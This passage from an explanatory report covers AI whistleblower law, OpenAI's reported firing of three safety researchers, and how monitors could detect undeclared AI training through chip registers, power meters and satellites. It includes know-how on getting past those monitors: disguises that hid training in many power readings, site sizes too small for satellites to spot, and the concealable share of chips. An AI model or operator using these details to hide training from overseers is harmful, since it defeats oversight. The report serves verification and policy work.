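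The federal AI whistleblower bill offers no rewards. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that AI staff might still receive a reward under the False Claims Act if their employer defrauded the government. A false claim about safety in a government contract might qualify, but a rushed test of a consumer product generally would not.

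In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but the bill was still pending in early November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised more oversight of AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has supporters in both parties, so the change of control won't necessarily hurt its chances.

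### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

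Before the dismissals, the researchers had been worried that new AI models would write out less of their reasoning. Many current models write it out before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Staff at AI companies discussed the new designs over the summer, and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, helped to write a similar one and discussed it with a board member.

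On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

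| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext for punishing safety advocacy or work with outsiders |
| Contact with outsiders | Signal was not an approved channel, but this was not the only reason | Korbak says talking to METR was his job; Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
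| An executive's email | Wang's access was not itself a problem | Wang says OpenAI gave her repeated access as the reason; she had asked it to remove the access, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |
| Confidential information | The three mishandled it | None of them shared it with anyone outside the company |

Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. It has not said publicly what the breach was, and the researchers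 say they never received a written explanation.

Both sides agree that at least some of the researchers used Signal to talk to an outsider. They dispute whether anyone passed on secrets and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. All three were outspoken about safety, which makes the dismissals look suspicious. But staff who often talk to outsiders also have more chances to break the rules about it, so the pattern fits both accounts. OpenAI's silence doesn't show which account is right, because employers often keep such details private whether or not they have a good case.

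Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 may not protect them. Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees, and the law protects warnings to managers. But a warning that future models may be harder to monitor might not describe a specific enough danger. METR and Greenblatt are not among the recipients listed in the law, so the law does not clearly protect conversations with them.

### Why others may stay silent

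Detection depends on what the remaining staff believe. If OpenAI punished the researchers for their advocacy, their colleagues have learned that speaking up is dangerous. If it dismissed them for a serious breach, their colleagues still don't know what the breach was or how to avoid being dismissed themselves, so a cautious employee may avoid outsiders altogether. In either case, staff now know that an investigation may extend to their personal phones.

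If this fear halved each of ten employees' chance of reporting from 5% to 2.5%, the chance that at least one spoke up would fall from 40% to 22%. Audits would also detect less. In the earlier example, an audit's detection rate was 0.34, based partly on a 70% chance that the relevant records reached the auditor. If nervous staff reduced that chance to 50%, the detection rate would fall to 0.24. Wang wrote on X that she worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

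Nobody has measured how the dismissals affected employees' willingness to raise concerns. Korbak, who is a party to the dispute, says the three dismissed researchers have heard from former colleagues who are afraid to do so. OpenAI says that critical debate about safety happens there every day and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it signed an agreement with METR in November. The press coverage may also make OpenAI more careful about dismissing safety staff.

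OpenAI had already fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Repeated disputes like these can frighten staff even if OpenAI was in the right each time.

In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three researchers asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The blogger Zvi regards these rules as an important early test of whether the company still welcomes such work. Anthropic has a rule of this kind, which tells staff to share information with METR except for certain categories, such as the design of its models. The rule keeps some evidence from evaluators, but employees don't have to guess what they may share.

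### Secrets and mistakes

Developers have good reasons to control what their staff reveal, since rivals and attackers could use it. Spying is also a concern. Free Press Journal reports that a Saudi national was arrested on suspicion of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, weeks before details of the dismissals emerged. A company that could never dismiss someone for leaking would struggle to protect its models from theft, and preventing theft is part of safety.

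Employees can also be wrong. An engineer may think the company skipped a test that another team ran. Suppose each of ten employees at a safe company has a 1% chance of making such a mistake and reporting it. The chance of at least one false alarm is then almost 10%. If every report led straight to a penalty, the gap between *q* and *f*, which determines deterrence, would be 0.40 − 0.10, or 0.30. If an investigation confirmed 90% of true reports and rejected 90% of mistaken ones, *q* would be 0.36 and *f* 0.01, and the gap would widen to 0.35. Reports should therefore be investigated before any penalty is imposed.

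Good internal channels can correct some mistakes before they reach a regulator. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented trouble, because well-run companies may attract more reports. In a small safety team, an anonymous channel may not conceal who wrote a report, since managers can often guess. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid managers from trying to find out.

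An employee who is unsure can also ask an independent expert first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit founded by Gitau's co-author Karl Koch, runs a service called Third Opinion that lets employees ask experts about a concern anonymously and without revealing confidential information. This could prevent a mistaken report or give a hesitant employee the confidence to make a correct one.

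Going to the press is the hardest case, because nobody can take back a published secret. Gitau and colleagues would protect employees who do so only if they had already reported the problem and nothing adequate had happened, if the danger was serious and imminent, or if they reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They would never protect the release of classified information. The third condition could become the easiest to meet, since employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs have more reason to expect retaliation.

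## Monitoring computing power and hidden development

Audits, incident reports and whistleblowing all depend on people inside a developer sharing what they know. Computing power is harder to keep private because outsiders hold much of the evidence. A frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, which manufacturers sell and cloud companies bill developers for renting. The chips also need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

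### What computing power can show

Researchers often count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). The largest AI data centre known to the research group Epoch AI in mid-2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which drew 1,246 MW and had the capacity of 1.475 million H100s.

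Monitors can roughly estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and how long they run. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If a run achieves 40% of that, 10,000 H100s need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. With 100,000 H100s it takes 29 days, and Colossus 2 could do it in two days. Because a large site can finish such a run so quickly, monitors have to look for undeclared work at known sites as well as for hidden sites, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats these as separate tasks.

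Records of computing and electricity use reveal little about safety work. A developer that skips its tests uses nearly as much electricity as one that does them, because training normally takes far more computing than testing. Auditors have to judge whether the tests were any good. But the records can help disprove a false claim about testing. If a company says it tested the finished model for twenty days before release, and training ended on 1 June and the release came on 6 June, the claim is false. The records can also reveal an unreleased model, or training during a promised pause.

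### Four kinds of record

| Proposal | What goes in | What an inspector checks | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large chip clusters | Each chip's owner and location | Whether the chips are where the register puts them | Smuggled chips; what any chip is doing | Needs laws and inspectors more than new technology |
| Reports by cloud providers | Who rents computing power, and how much | Whether big customers have declared their training runs | Developers that own their data centres | Providers already meter use for billing |
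| Training records | Saved versions of the model, its data and its settings | Whether repeating part of the run gives the same result | Runs that nobody declared | At the design stage |
| Chip-level reporting | Logs or snapshots that the chip makes itself | Whether they match the declared work | Chips without the feature; altered logs | Needs more development |

A register is practical because so few companies make the chips. A single manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so a register could begin at the factory. Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million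 of the rest.

Smuggling could leave a register of AI chips incomplete. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000, so if the middle estimate is right, less than half of the smuggling had become public.

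Reports by cloud providers would cover some of the largest sites. Epoch AI lists Amazon and Oracle as the companies behind the big data centres that serve Anthropic and OpenAI. But a developer training at its own site has no provider to report it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying international agreements. Five include reports on the use of computing power, and only two would require providers to check who their customers are.

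Training records are the most ambitious idea, because they could show what the chips were doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design with three parts. Software on the chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights for an inspector to retrieve. The developer keeps enough information about the training run to prove how it produced those weights. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.

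An inspector can start from one saved version of the model, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next saved version. Suppose a run has 1,000 such stretches and the developer has falsified 50. Repeating 60 stretches chosen at random takes 6% of the original computing and has about a 96% chance of including at least one false stretch. The comparison is difficult because, as a commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* points out, repeating a training step doesn't normally give exactly the same numbers, and each step depends on the ones before it. The inspector has to tolerate harmless differences without accepting false records.

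Later designs rely less on the developer's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes placing devices on every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. The devices compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. An auditor can later demand the original data, confirm that it matches the hash and have a secure facility check it against the rules. This is meant to stop anyone from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

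*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds a check on a site's total computing work. Secure chips outside the operator's control repeat samples of the declared work, while power meters help estimate the total. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^26 operations in 30 days. If the declared work accounts for 80% of that, the remaining 2 × 10^25 operations are twice the European Union's threshold. The gap might also mean that the chips stood idle or worked inefficiently, so it justifies questioning the operator but not imposing a penalty.

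With chip-level reporting, the operator physically controls the device that produces the evidence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the hardware for such reporting needs more development and that no single verification method is foolproof.

### Reading the power meter

A meter on the power cable into a building avoids that problem, because someone other than the operator can install and guard it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, worked out how much such a meter could show.

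During training, the chips all calculate at once and then exchange results, and the exchange takes less power. The cycle repeats about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering customers' questions produces no such rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing. The training rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues used a sonar method for tracking drifting signals.

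In simulations of an operator who made no effort to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of eight disguises tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of those runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same quality by 93% to 267%.

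These results are promising, but the power data came from a model, not a working data centre. The meter detects a regular rhythm in power use, so other equipment with a similar cycle can also set it off. Because many data centres train models legally, the meter helps most where an operator has declared that it does no training or has agreed to stop.

### Finding a site that nobody has declared

All this assumes that monitors know where the data centre is. They usually do for the very largest sites, because construction shows up in satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI uses both to map data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that the map, which was limited to large sites, covered only about 15% of the world's AI computing in November 2025.

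Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can in practice identify data centres only above about 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Above that size, a data centre's cooling equipment usually distinguishes it from other buildings. The estimate rests on a single analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to identify smaller ones.

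Koopmanschap and Barten say that monitors cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is actively concealing it. A site at the top of that range could complete a training run at California's threshold in about a month. Some proposals would require monitors to find far smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring clusters of as few as 16 H100s. Satellites have no realistic chance of finding clusters that small, so monitors would have to rely on sales records and informants.

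### Combining weak signals

Suppose satellites, electricity records and informants each have a 0.3 chance of revealing a hidden project. If they work independently, the chance that none of them reveals it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so the chance that at least one does is about 0.66.

The three detection methods may not be independent, because satellites and electricity records both work best on large sites. In an extreme case, half of all hidden projects are large and each method finds 60% of them, while the other half are small and no method finds any. Each method still finds 30% of projects overall, but the three together find only 47%. Adding a fourth method that worked on small sites would help more than improving the satellites.

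Combining the methods also increases false alarms. If each method flags 5% of innocent sites, the three together flag 14%. Requiring at least two methods to agree would cut that to 0.7%, but it would also cut the chance of finding a real project from 66% to 22%.

### What an alert means

The rarer violations are, the likelier it is that an alert is false. If *v* is the share of sites that break the rules, and *d* and *f* are the detection and false alarm rates as before, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is genuine:

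*dv*/(*dv* + *f*(1 − *v*)).

Suppose 1,000 data centres declare that they do no training, and two are lying. The table applies the rule to the power meter in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations and to the three weak methods.

| Test | Real violations flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that an alert is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three weak methods | 1.3 | 142 | 1% |
| At least two of three weak methods | 0.4 | 7 | 6% |
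| Power meter, five minutes, no disguise | 1.9 | 10 | 16% |
| Power meter, one day, best disguise | 1.7 | 1 | 64% |

The percentages depend as much on the base rate as on the test. If the operators of 20 of the 1,000 sites were lying, the 16% in the third row would rise to 66%.

Constant monitoring also gives errors more chances to occur. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% a day, 998 innocent sites would produce about one false alert a day, or 364 a year. A second alert at the same site would be strong evidence if errors were random, but harmless equipment that mimics the rhythm of training would set off the meter repeatedly.

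An alert, like an employee's report, needs investigation before anyone imposes a penalty. A mistaken accusation between rival states could end an agreement. Investigating usually means letting inspectors in, which a state may refuse to do.

### Why states may refuse inspectors

A government that refuses inspections may only be protecting ordinary secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races are expensive and an agreement could save them money. They argue that each side has to see enough of the other's arms to be sure it is complying, but that seeing so much can threaten the other side's security. If the least openness that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, they make no agreement.

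The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that monitoring can reveal a state's other capabilities, or targets to attack. In AI, an inspector who checks a training run closely might learn how to build the model, and a map of data centres would help an enemy choose targets in a war.

Civilian uses make computing power harder to monitor. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to give up the civilian ones. The same AI chips can be used to run a customer service chatbot or plan a military operation. Counting the chips exposes little sensitive information but gives only weak evidence of how they are used. Inspectors could get better evidence by examining the computations the chips run, but this would expose more sensitive information.

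The main technical reply is that a state could prove one fact without revealing the rest. A power meter, for example, records only how much electricity a site uses. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests installing special-purpose devices in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could examine confidential records without showing them to anyone. According to the paper, this is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes equipment that could be added to existing data centres, but presents the design as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. Each side would still need to be sure that the other's equipment was not a spying device.

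Monitoring also doesn't have to be perfect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that it only has to make the expected loss from being caught larger than the gain, which is the deterrence condition *qL* > *G*. Inspectors could then avoid examining the most sensitive secrets. One objection, from the commenter who doubted that training is easy to repeat, is that this works only if an alert really means cheating. The objection is strong when violations are rare, as the table of alerts shows. The gain from cheating may also be enormous if a state believes secret AI could give it a decisive military advantage.

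Better technology could make more agreements safe to sign, but Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must first be open to making a deal, and they do not seem to be at present.

Inside one country the problem is smaller, because a government can order its own companies to admit inspectors and can punish inspectors who leak.

### How long a secret project could last

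The most detailed recent estimates come from Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. Most of its figures concern how much computing power a state could hide and how far it could advance its AI with that power, rather than when others would notice.

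*Introducing Plan A* reports that the group expects the two governments to be able to trace 98.5% of existing chips. A state that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. According to a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began a year before the deal, it could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate at one point was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about the capacity of Colossus 2. The scenario gives a secret project a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, according to a line quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog.

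These are forecasters' judgements, and the group says its own members disagreed about secret projects. Tracing 98.5% of chips is also far better than the 78% that Epoch AI traced to an owner, although governments would have customer records that it lacked. The reader who quoted the 10% figure objects that China might cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States down even if China's secret project never won.

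The longer a secret project runs, the more chances monitors have to find it. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 10% chance of discovering it each year. Their chance of discovering it is 65% over ten years but only 27% over three. Finding the project before it succeeds therefore matters more than how soon they find it, and technical progress gives them less time to do so.

Progress also makes projects physically smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the computing a chip does per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, work that needs 130 MW today would fall below the 10 MW limit for satellite detection in about five and a half years. If better algorithms also halved the computing required each year, it would take just over two years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement would have to keep lowering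 its threshold, which would make it cover more sites that are harder to find.

Developers may not always need one big site. In his newsletter *Import AI 398* (2025), Clark describes Google DeepMind research on training a model across computers with slower connections between them, and expects such methods to complicate policies based on controlling computing power. Each site would then draw less power and look more ordinary. Developers would still have to get the chips from somewhere, so sales records would lose less of their usefulness than satellite images would.

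Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments track every new chip from the factory, monitors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Every year of untracked sales makes that search larger, which is a reason to start a chip register early.
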